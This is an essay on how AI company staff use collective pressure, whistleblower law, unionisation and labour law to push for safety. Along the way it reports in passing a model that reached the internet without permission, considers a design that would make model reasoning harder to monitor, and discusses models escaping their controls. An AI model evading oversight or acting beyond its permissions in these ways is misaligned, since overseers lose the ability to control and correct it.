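Coxon and Robinson each resigned alone, and their companies could carry on without them. Staff who act together can threaten a company with a larger loss. Their bargaining power depends on what each side would lose without an agreement, because the side with less to lose can hold out longer.

At the invented AI company, the safety lead wants six weeks of testing. Waiting would leave the company $150 million worse off than launching on Monday, after allowing for the damage it would have to pay for. Suppose a researcher threatens to resign unless the company waits. Colleagues can cover most of her work, so her departure would delay the next model by two days and cost about $10 million. If twelve leading researchers left together, nobody could cover for them, and the next model might be twelve weeks late. That delay would cost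 $400 million, so the company would rather wait for the tests than lose all twelve.

Managers also have to believe the threat. If each of the twelve had $3.12 million in unvested options, like the researcher in the earlier example, managers might doubt that they would leave. A 25% chance of losing them would cost the company an expected $100 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so it would refuse. It would wait only if it put the chance above 37.5%. The limited release described earlier costs the company only $35 million more than a full launch, so a 9% chance of losing the twelve would be enough for it to agree. Staff in this position should win cheap demands fairly often and expensive ones rarely, even if executives dislike both.

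AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because so few people can do their work. Curi reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, writes that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Much of her account comes from supporters of a union there, who have an interest in making staff sound powerful. Workers with scarce skills can also bargain well alone, at least over pay, which may be one reason only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

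### Four campaigns

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out technology designed to cause harm, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that act without human control, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist too. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, despite objections from more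 than 600 employees. The deal could allow the uses that Anthropic had refused, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

The campaign at OpenAI concerned personal political donations by its president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend without limit on elections), and pledged another $25 million for 2026. The group opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". By February the Brockmans' political donations were making some staff uncomfortable, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Brockman replied by appealing to the company's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures".

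The dispute continued. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages in which, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, staff warned that the gifts were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* reported that at the end of September Brockman told colleagues the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had no plans to give more.

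The table compares these campaigns with "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development.

| Campaign | What staff wanted | How many took part | Cost to the company of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google to stop working on the programme | Thousands | One contract | Google let the contract expire |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Google and OpenAI to keep limits on military use | Nearly 1,000 | Pentagon business, and perhaps retaliation | Google agreed to classified work |
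| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | The US government to support tools for slowing AI | More than 1,200 | Almost nothing at first | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Brockman's donations, 2026 | OpenAI's president to stop funding the super PAC | Unknown | Perhaps some political influence | He dropped the second $25 million |

### Cheap demands and expensive ones

Staff got what they asked for when the company had little to lose by agreeing. Google earned most of its money from advertising in 2018 and could easily do without Maven, and Brockman saved money by giving way. Google had more to lose in 2026, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. The company's potential losses seem to have mattered more than the number of signatures.

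Executives already agreed with staff in only one of the successes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders supported "Pacing the Frontier" from the start, but Google had chosen to work on Maven and Brockman had chosen to make his donations. Both changed course after staff objected, so collective pressure probably influenced their decisions.

Pressure also came from outside the company. Customers had organised a boycott of ChatGPT over Brockman's politics, and Congressman Greg Casar credited progressives with making the super PAC "toxic". Brockman's message mentioned the company's image as well as the distraction. He gave way only after the group had his first $25 million, as Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) pointed out. In October the group was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group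 he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given it another $50 million.

OpenAI's recent support for regulation might be a bigger concession. Employees told Curi that they had helped persuade the company to back a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An auditor could delay a launch. But OpenAI said it took these positions because its technology was advancing so quickly, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives now thought some regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it. If so, OpenAI may have had less to lose by supporting the bills than by fighting them.

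The letter that brought Altman back in November 2023 shows that staff can win something large. Almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave together, another employer was ready to hire them, and investors wanted the same result. None of the four campaigns in the table had all those advantages. Four campaigns are too few to prove that cost decides the outcome, and outsiders seldom hear about small requests that managers grant quietly.

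Even a success may not last. Google later scrapped its commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The Pentagon carried on with Maven without Google, and has reportedly used it to choose targets in the war with Iran. Similarly, if safety staff persuaded one company not to train a dangerous model, that company could later change its mind, or another could train one instead.

### What did everyone agree to in July?

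"Pacing the Frontier" is the best test so far of an appeal to shared goals, because chief executives, safety researchers and product staff all signed it. According to Mowshowitz, such a range of people signed partly because the drafters asked for preparation rather than a slowdown, wrote of "pacing" rather than pausing, and did not spell out the worst dangers.

Nate Soares of MIRI, which works on the risk of human extinction from AI, accused the drafters of "softpedaling". He suspected that ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean security breaches, while signatories would understand it to include machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was right because it let more people sign.

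The ambiguity postponed the argument about when to slow down. In its endorsement, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", while Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, said the world was already in a "deadly race". Both could support building a way to slow AI development, but they might disagree about when to use it.

The signatories also wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Amodei and more than 1,200 others therefore agreed that good intentions inside one company would not be enough. In September, when staff were urging executives to pause, Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, two attendees told the New York Times in a report republished by The Irish Times. He and his staff now agreed more closely on the goal, but each company was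 still waiting for the others to slow down.

The government was slow to act. By October, Trump had secured a voluntary agreement in which six technology executives promised to work with independent auditors and to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems. These promises are useful, but the statement had asked for an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of development.

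The statement did give people information about one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, became more hopeful about the future partly because so many employees had signed. In the two-company game, a company that fears disaster enough may slow down simply because it is confident that its rival will go slowly. "We Will Not Be Divided" had a similar purpose, and said that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

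### From petitions to lasting organisations

A petition shows what people think on one day, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. In September 2026, some employees joked to the New York Times that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

Two days after Coxon resigned, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reported in November that the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other forms of organisation. It has no publicly known agreement with any company, so its influence is still hard to judge.

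In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at Google DeepMind in London voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition (Communication Workers Union, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). Recognition would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, describes the vote as an attempt to form the world's first union at a frontier developer.

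Military work was the main grievance. A DeepMind employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that managers had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had given "non-answers" at staff meetings. The employee said people who had joined to benefit humanity felt "betrayed". In this dispute, staff judged their managers by the company's mission.

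The organisers want an end to Israeli and US military use of Google's AI, an independent ethics body, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. They have also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work that significantly improves products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. A research strike would threaten Google's future lead but leave current services running, so it might take longer to hurt the company than a walkout. It would also be harder for managers to detect.

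Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. If talks failed, the unions could ask an independent committee to impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). As of 1 December, a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was approaching. Since April, a union has needed only a majority of the votes cast, according to the British government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. The old rule also required support from 40% of the workforce concerned, or about 480 people at DeepMind.

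The 98% vote in May is a poor guide to the ballot because only union members took part. Hundreds of people at the British offices of Rockstar Games had supported the union there, but staff voted 75.3% against recognition in November, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

Winning might also give DeepMind's staff less than they want. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and that business strategy is understood to be outside the scope of those talks. According to Steinhorn's sources, DeepMind's managers now argue that staff cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on. Fox noticed firms setting the same limit on bargaining in the 1960s.

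Recognition could still help indirectly by providing staff with representatives, regular meetings and practice at acting together. Staff have found acting together difficult so far. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who helped organise the union drive, resigned in October and said, "We should have gone on strike this year," according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Her own protest in April was to stop working by using sick leave and holiday. She also published a clause in DeepMind's contracts that banned researchers for life from disparaging the company, and Steinhorn reported that the company then began looking at changing it. This is another minor concession, and it followed a public resignation.

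### Matching refusals at rival companies

Alexander argues that AI researchers do not need an officially recognised union. If a dozen of the best threaten to leave, he writes, the company will want to negotiate whether or not the law requires it. He proposes that staff form their own organisation and call it a "research council" if "union" sounds too hostile. US labour law gives some protection even to two employees acting together over their working conditions.

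His list of demands is mostly modest. Staff could press for fairer treatment of anyone the company accuses of leaking, more information about how much computing power goes to safety, and a deadline for giving outside evaluators the access that executives promised. He thinks executives might benefit too, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a company's promises if its own staff were ready to protest broken ones.

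His most ambitious idea deals with the problem that defeated the Maven protesters. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build a "looped transformer", a design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike against the same design. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first.

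The two-company game shows why staff at both companies have to refuse. If staff at just one company force it to go slowly, its rival takes most of the profit and the chance of disaster falls only from 5% to 3%. Credible strike threats at both companies could work like the fine for hurrying and bring the chance down to 1%. Executives who feared AI might welcome these threats, because they would remove the executives' reason to race.

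Alexander acknowledges that unions at two companies could not stop a third from building the design, but he hopes their agreement would give the rest of the industry or the government a standard to copy. He also says his example may be on the edge of what is legal. Staff would have to know what their own company was building and tell people at a rival enough to coordinate. That would be frightening soon after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a leak investigation. But a promise not to build one specific design would be much easier to check than a promise not to go too fast.

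### Can a divided workforce bargain?

Staff who distrust their company's direction may want different things. Liguori thinks worry about AI escaping human control distracts from military decisions people are making now. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry cared more about human extinction than about defence contracts. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also disagreed about a lasting ban.

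Unions have always contained people who disagree, and they bargain over the demands that enough members share. Alexander suggests starting with the automation of AI research, because it threatens researchers' jobs as well as everyone's safety, and so might attract colleagues who do not fear extinction. But a company could settle the employment part alone, for example by guaranteeing researchers their salaries for ten years, and many might then stop objecting while the automation continued. To prevent this, an organisation would have to settle its safety demands before, or together with, its demands over jobs.

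A few essential people can also apply pressure without winning over the majority, which makes organising easier but raises a different problem.

### Who chose the researchers?

One objection to staff pressure is that nobody elected AI researchers, who are richer and more technically minded than most of the people their decisions affect. The objection is especially serious over military work, because an elected government had asked for the technology, and voters can remove a government, unlike a research team, if they dislike its defence policy.

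Nobody elected the executives or investors either, and their decisions expose the same public to risk. Researchers are also ordinarily free to decline a project. But this reply is weaker when almost everyone able to do the work refuses together, because they then have something close to a veto. Staff used a similar power in 2023 to restore a chief executive, so the public cannot assume that they will always use it for caution.

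Staff have a better claim when they ask a company to accept decisions made by people who answer to the public. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to act. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, said that democratic processes should decide the pace of development, but that voters and politicians need better information from the companies to do so. Staff could help supply that information by demanding audits, publication of incidents and protection for people who speak up. A strike that lasts until outside evaluators have reported on a model is easier to defend on these grounds than one meant to prevent the model from ever existing.

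Curi's sources said policymakers in Washington found AI companies inconsistent because they opposed some regulations and later supported others. One person close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Any deal the companies make with the government may now also need the consent of their leading scientists.

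Researchers do not cause all of this inconsistency. Brockman signed Trump's safety agreement while the super PAC he had funded was helping candidates who opposed restrictions on AI. Some reversals may also be reasonable responses to events such as the Hugging Face intrusion. A formal staff organisation might even make companies more predictable. Officials would know whom to consult, and executives would know before signing a deal whether staff accepted it, whereas now they may find out from an open letter.

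### What happens when AI does the research?

All this leverage depends on companies needing their researchers. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in research published in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its own software. Alexander thinks AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted to unionise before their company could claim to have replaced them.

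Suppose AI at the invented company could do enough of the twelve researchers' work that losing them would delay the next model by only three weeks. Their departure would then cost the company $100 million instead of $400 million. The delay they want would cost $150 million, so the company would refuse it even if it were certain they would leave. They could still win the limited release, which would cost only $35 million.

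Staff bargaining power may not shrink smoothly, however. If AI does most of the research but a few people still have to check its results, they could hold up the whole process. A small group might be easier to win over with money, but it would also be harder to replace. If safety staff went on strike because they did not trust an AI system, replacing them with that system would be hard to justify to a regulator. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over control of AI development to a system that was not clearly aligned.

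Staff who expect to lose their leverage should use it to secure things that will outlast it, such as laws or contracts that outsiders can enforce. They may also be tempted to make demands before they have worked out what they want. Managers, by contrast, have an incentive to delay, because each month of talks may leave them less dependent on those staff. DeepMind's staff asked for recognition in May 2026 and had not voted by the start of December, although ordinary procedure explains at least some of that wait.

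## What does the law protect when staff object?

Laws could outlast the bargaining power AI researchers have now, but existing laws protect objectors unevenly. Suppose a researcher at the invented AI company thinks Monday's launch is unsafe. She tests models in California, manages nobody, and has $3.12 million in unvested options. She could tell her manager, a regulator or the press, or join her colleagues in refusing to work. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so her job is protected only if a law covers what she does.

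### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Courts then have a definite standard to apply, because lawmakers have already decided which conduct is wrong. If the laws protected every warning, judges would have to decide which fears were reasonable, and an employee who lost an argument about strategy could claim to be a whistleblower. But the rule works poorly for new technology, because people often discover its dangers before any law covers them.

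California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, follows this rule. Federal law protects private-sector workers less consistently, because Congress has dealt with one industry or type of wrongdoing at a time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It has covered Anthropic's staff since November 2026, but a company that has warned investors about "existential risks to humanity" has not obviously deceived them by taking those risks.

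In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism as long as staff didn't reveal trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

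Federal law still has this gap. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

### Telling a manager

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Under the text published by FindLaw, a "covered employee" may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The report can go to a manager with authority over the employee, another covered employee who can investigate, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority.

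The law covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher tests models, so she probably qualifies, but someone who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did, might not. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include everyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might include only some of the safety team. The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models.

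A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The researcher fears a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, which is easily large enough for the law to cover. Her warning may qualify if she expects the model to attack banks on its own, but not if she expects criminals to direct the attack, even if the damage would be the same. A court would also have to decide whether a 1% chance is "material".

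This test is demanding. An OpenAI team saw a warning sign in May 2026, when a model reached the internet without permission, but the break-in that followed in July exposed only a limited amount of private data. To be protected for reporting a danger that broke no law, a covered employee would have had to argue that the May episode pointed to a far larger disaster.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that SB 53 leaves out thousands of junior staff, freelancers and outside partners. The criticism is fair for warnings about dangers that break no law. But under the older section 1102.5, any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself without showing that anyone might die.

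Protection for reporting violations of SB 53 may be more useful than protection for reporting catastrophic risks, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company committed in its framework to six weeks of testing and managers skipped them, a researcher could report a broken rule instead of trying to prove a catastrophic risk. She would have much less to report if the framework were vague.

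Large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. It must also share reports with its directors and officers every quarter, but not share a report with anyone accused in it.

An employee can use this channel if she sincerely believes there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if managers identified and punished her. The law doesn't forbid managers from trying to identify her. Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that companies check which employees opened a leaked document most often, and that someone who complains internally before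 leaking is easy to trace.

### Telling a regulator

The researcher can go to California's Attorney General without telling her manager first. If she calls the state's whistleblower hotline, officials must keep her identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

Even if the law fully protects her, her report may achieve little, and the launch could still go ahead on Monday. The Institute for Law & AI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state office receiving incident reports lacks clear power to make companies change course.

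If the company fired her for the report, she could sue. She would have to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A judge could order temporary relief while the case continued, and would have to consider whether her treatment might make her colleagues afraid to speak up.

Shifting the burden of proof in this way matters because a company can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

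Lawyers disagree about the penalties for retaliation under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warns employers of fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that figure applies to the law's other duties and that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The Institute's reading fits the statute better because the whistleblower section sets no fine of its own. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10,000 every five seconds, so a lawsuit over lost pay and stock options is a stronger deterrent than the fine.

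New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and serious harm to even one person can be enough. They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It doesn't itself prohibit retaliation, but it creates duties for large developers, and employees can report breaches of those duties under the general law.

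A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would set a similar standard for the whole country. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who has just found a danger may therefore have to show that the company is handling it badly.

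Under the bill, a person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if 180 days passed without a final decision. Someone who won would get their job back with the same seniority, plus twice the pay they had lost. Employers could not use a contract or compulsory arbitration to remove these rights.

The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), although its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. In June he had also proposed adding nearly identical rules to the annual defence bill, but that bill's future was uncertain after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new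 Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Federal action could also weaken state protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a House package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Employees could gain or lose protection, depending on how the final text treated SB 53's whistleblower rules.

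In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A dangerous launch that would be legal in Texas may therefore be illegal in the EU, and the person reporting it would not need a special rule protecting reports of legal dangers. But the directive works through each member country's laws, so a colleague in Dublin would have a much clearer claim than the researcher in California.

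| Law | Status, December 2026 | Who it protects | Does it cover lawful dangers? | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | In force | Employees | No | Managers and public agencies |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for serious AI risks | Only catastrophic ones | Managers, the Attorney General, federal authorities |
| New York, general law | In force | Employees and many contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies |
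| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, police and Congress |
| EU directive | In force | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Only acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules | The company, authorities and sometimes the public |

### Telling the press

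American law protects the researcher least if she talks to a journalist. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists the press or the public among the recipients of disclosures, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes SB 53 as protecting covered employees who warn the public.

Courts can deny protection to employees who report concerns to someone the law does not list. Boeing fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In 2011 a federal appeals court, whose rulings also cover California, held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect them because it covered reports to managers, federal agencies and Congress, but not to the press.

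The new measures would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo when OpenAI threatened his vested equity to stop him from criticising it publicly. SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to prevent covered employees from going to the authorities, and the federal bill would make the rights it creates impossible to waive, but neither prohibits a company from demanding public silence.

European rules are more generous. The directive protects someone who tells the public about a breach if she has reported it to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action, usually within three months. It also protects her if she goes public immediately because she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. With a launch due on Monday, only the second route would be fast enough.

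Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but British law protects reports of a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is lawful. It can also protect disclosures to the press, under stricter conditions.

### Secrets worth keeping

Companies have good reasons to object to a broad right for staff to take safety concerns to the press. A hostile government or criminal group that stole a model could use its abilities without its safeguards, and a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls might help someone repeat the escape. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it causes injury or damage to property.

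Senate bill S. 5601 would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and prevent theft, and to report acute national security risks within 72 hours (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). Rules like these could lead companies to watch their staff more closely, which would make it harder for them to object anonymously.

Security and whistleblowing can also support each other. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report that a company has left its best models open to theft. Trade-secret law already gives immunity to people who disclose secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal.

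The need for secrecy justifies sending sensitive details to officials who can protect them and have the expertise to judge them, but it doesn't justify banning all criticism. The researcher could say publicly that she thinks her company should wait six weeks, and saying so wouldn't reveal anything that would help a thief.

### Refusing together

If the researcher refuses the work alone, California protects her only if doing it would break the law. She may have more protection if colleagues join her. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to concerted activity, which means acting together for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court applied the Act to protect seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop. Alexander is therefore right that two employees can have legal protection without a recognised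 union.

He doesn't mention that the Act leaves out supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others for the employer. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make or carry out company policy. Several of the dozen researchers whose departure would most hurt a company probably lead teams, and the company could legally fire them for joining a strike.

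Under this exclusion, staff may also lose protection by gaining influence. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively controlled its academic policy. A company that gave its safety staff real power over launches might legally make them managers, and so remove their right to act together.

The employees' purpose also matters. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that it did not protect a call nurses had made to a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board's reason was that the nurses were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. AI staff who object in order to protect people outside the company are in a similar position. However, the Board's members change with the government, and later rulings may differ.

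Alexander argues that many safety demands are also demands about working conditions. His case is strongest for fair discipline and for the staffing of safety teams, which affects workloads. He also expects researchers to fight the automation of their own jobs, which is clearly a working condition. The case for outside audits is more doubtful. He accepts that the end of the world would probably not count as a working condition, because it would damage everything else just as much.

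Even if the researchers formed a recognised union, the company would not have to bargain over most of what worries them. Employers generally have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, and over how a business decision affects jobs, but they can usually make the decision itself without bargaining. In 1981 the Supreme Court gave product type and design as examples of decisions that affect employment only indirectly.

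Employees can also lose protection because of how they protest. The Board has long held that staff may not stay at work, collect their pay and refuse only the tasks they dislike. That rule is a serious problem for Alexander's main example, in which OpenAI's staff refuse to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They would be safer if they all walked out, but only if their purpose qualified for protection.

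Since 1938, companies have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. Replaced strikers who offer to return unconditionally generally have a right to be recalled when suitable jobs open up, so Alexander goes too far in saying that a company can fire them because their jobs are filled. A company cannot permanently replace people who are striking against its own violation of labour law, such as firing a colleague for organising.

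Staff who make public statements as a group also risk losing legal protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Researchers who call their company's model dangerous are therefore better protected if they can honestly link the complaint to their working conditions.

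California leaves most of these questions to federal law, and European countries set their own rules on strikes. German courts generally allow only strikes that a union calls to win a collective agreement, so a walkout over a model's design would be hard to defend there.

### Can two unions agree to slow down?

Alexander also hopes that unions at rival companies could make agreements that antitrust law would bar their employers from making. Antitrust law does treat workers differently. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not a commodity, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that a union is generally exempt when it pursues its own interests and does not combine with outside groups such as employers.

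The second condition is harder to meet. In 1945 the Supreme Court refused to exempt a New York electricians' union from antitrust law because it had joined local manufacturers and contractors to shut out competing equipment. If Sam Altman encouraged OpenAI's staff to arrange matching refusals with Anthropic's staff, a court might see an agreement between the two companies, made through their employees. Alexander acknowledges the danger of a "nod-and-wink deal".

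Agreements between a union and an employer have a separate exemption, which is strongest for pay, hours and conditions. A contract not to build a particular kind of model has little to do with those subjects. The unions' members would also have to avoid sharing trade secrets, which labour law gives them no right to disclose.

Alexander thinks the penalties for a borderline deal would probably be weak. He may be too optimistic, because customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. An agreement that each group of staff reached independently about its own working conditions would be safer but would do less to slow AI development.

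### The remaining gaps

In the United States, the riskiest things the researcher can do are to tell the press about a danger that breaks no law and to refuse lawful work on her own. Walking out with colleagues to protect the public is also risky unless they can tie the walkout to their working conditions, and even then her supervisor can't safely join them. In California, staff without safety duties have no clear protection when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

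The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would largely close the last of these gaps but leave the others open. It would also work slowly. If the company fired the researcher on Friday for objecting, the model would still go on sale on Monday, and she might have to wait six months to take her case to court.

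## Can a company bind itself to put safety before speed?

A researcher who lost her job for objecting to Monday's launch might wait six months for a legal remedy. Her company could protect the public sooner by deciding in advance when it will delay a launch, and by making that decision hard to reverse.

Suppose the invented AI company promises in January that it will test any model for six more weeks if the first results look bad. The promise helps it hire careful researchers and costs nothing yet. In June a model gives bad results, and waiting would leave the company $150 million worse off than launching. Breaking the promise would cost it $300 million in lost staff and customers if everyone found out, but managers put the chance of that at 20%. The company launches because the expected cost of breaking the promise, $60 million, is less than the cost of waiting.

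If outsiders were certain to notice, the company would wait. But if it could rewrite the rule in May, with a reassuring explanation, for $100 million in lost trust, it would do that instead because it would cost less than waiting. So a promise restrains a company only if somebody can enforce it and the company can't cheaply change it.

A promise that nobody could ever change would also be a mistake, since the bad results might come from a faulty test. Somebody has to be able to release the company from its promise, and it matters who. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, argues that people without a conflict of interest should take part in any decision that risks a disaster. He worries about financial interests, but also about people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically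 about its dangers. By this reasoning, a safety lead is a poor judge of her own safeguards even if she owns no shares in the company.

### Public benefit corporations

Like Anthropic, OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Besides balancing profit against a stated public purpose, the directors of such a company must consider the people its conduct affects. Anthropic warns investors that it may therefore delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

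This form doesn't require directors to choose caution, but it protects those who do, because shareholders can't complain that the directors' only duty was to make a profit. The invented company's directors could lawfully wait six weeks. They could probably also launch on Monday, as long as they had considered the danger and had no personal stake in the decision.

The people at risk have no right to sue. Only shareholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, and in a listed company they need about $2 million of stock to sue. Most shareholders would gain from an earlier launch. Delaware also normally lets a majority of shareholders turn a public benefit corporation into an ordinary company, unless its charter requires a larger vote.

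### OpenAI's foundation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. OpenAI agreed on this arrangement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which began as a committee of OpenAI's board in 2024, can stop a release.

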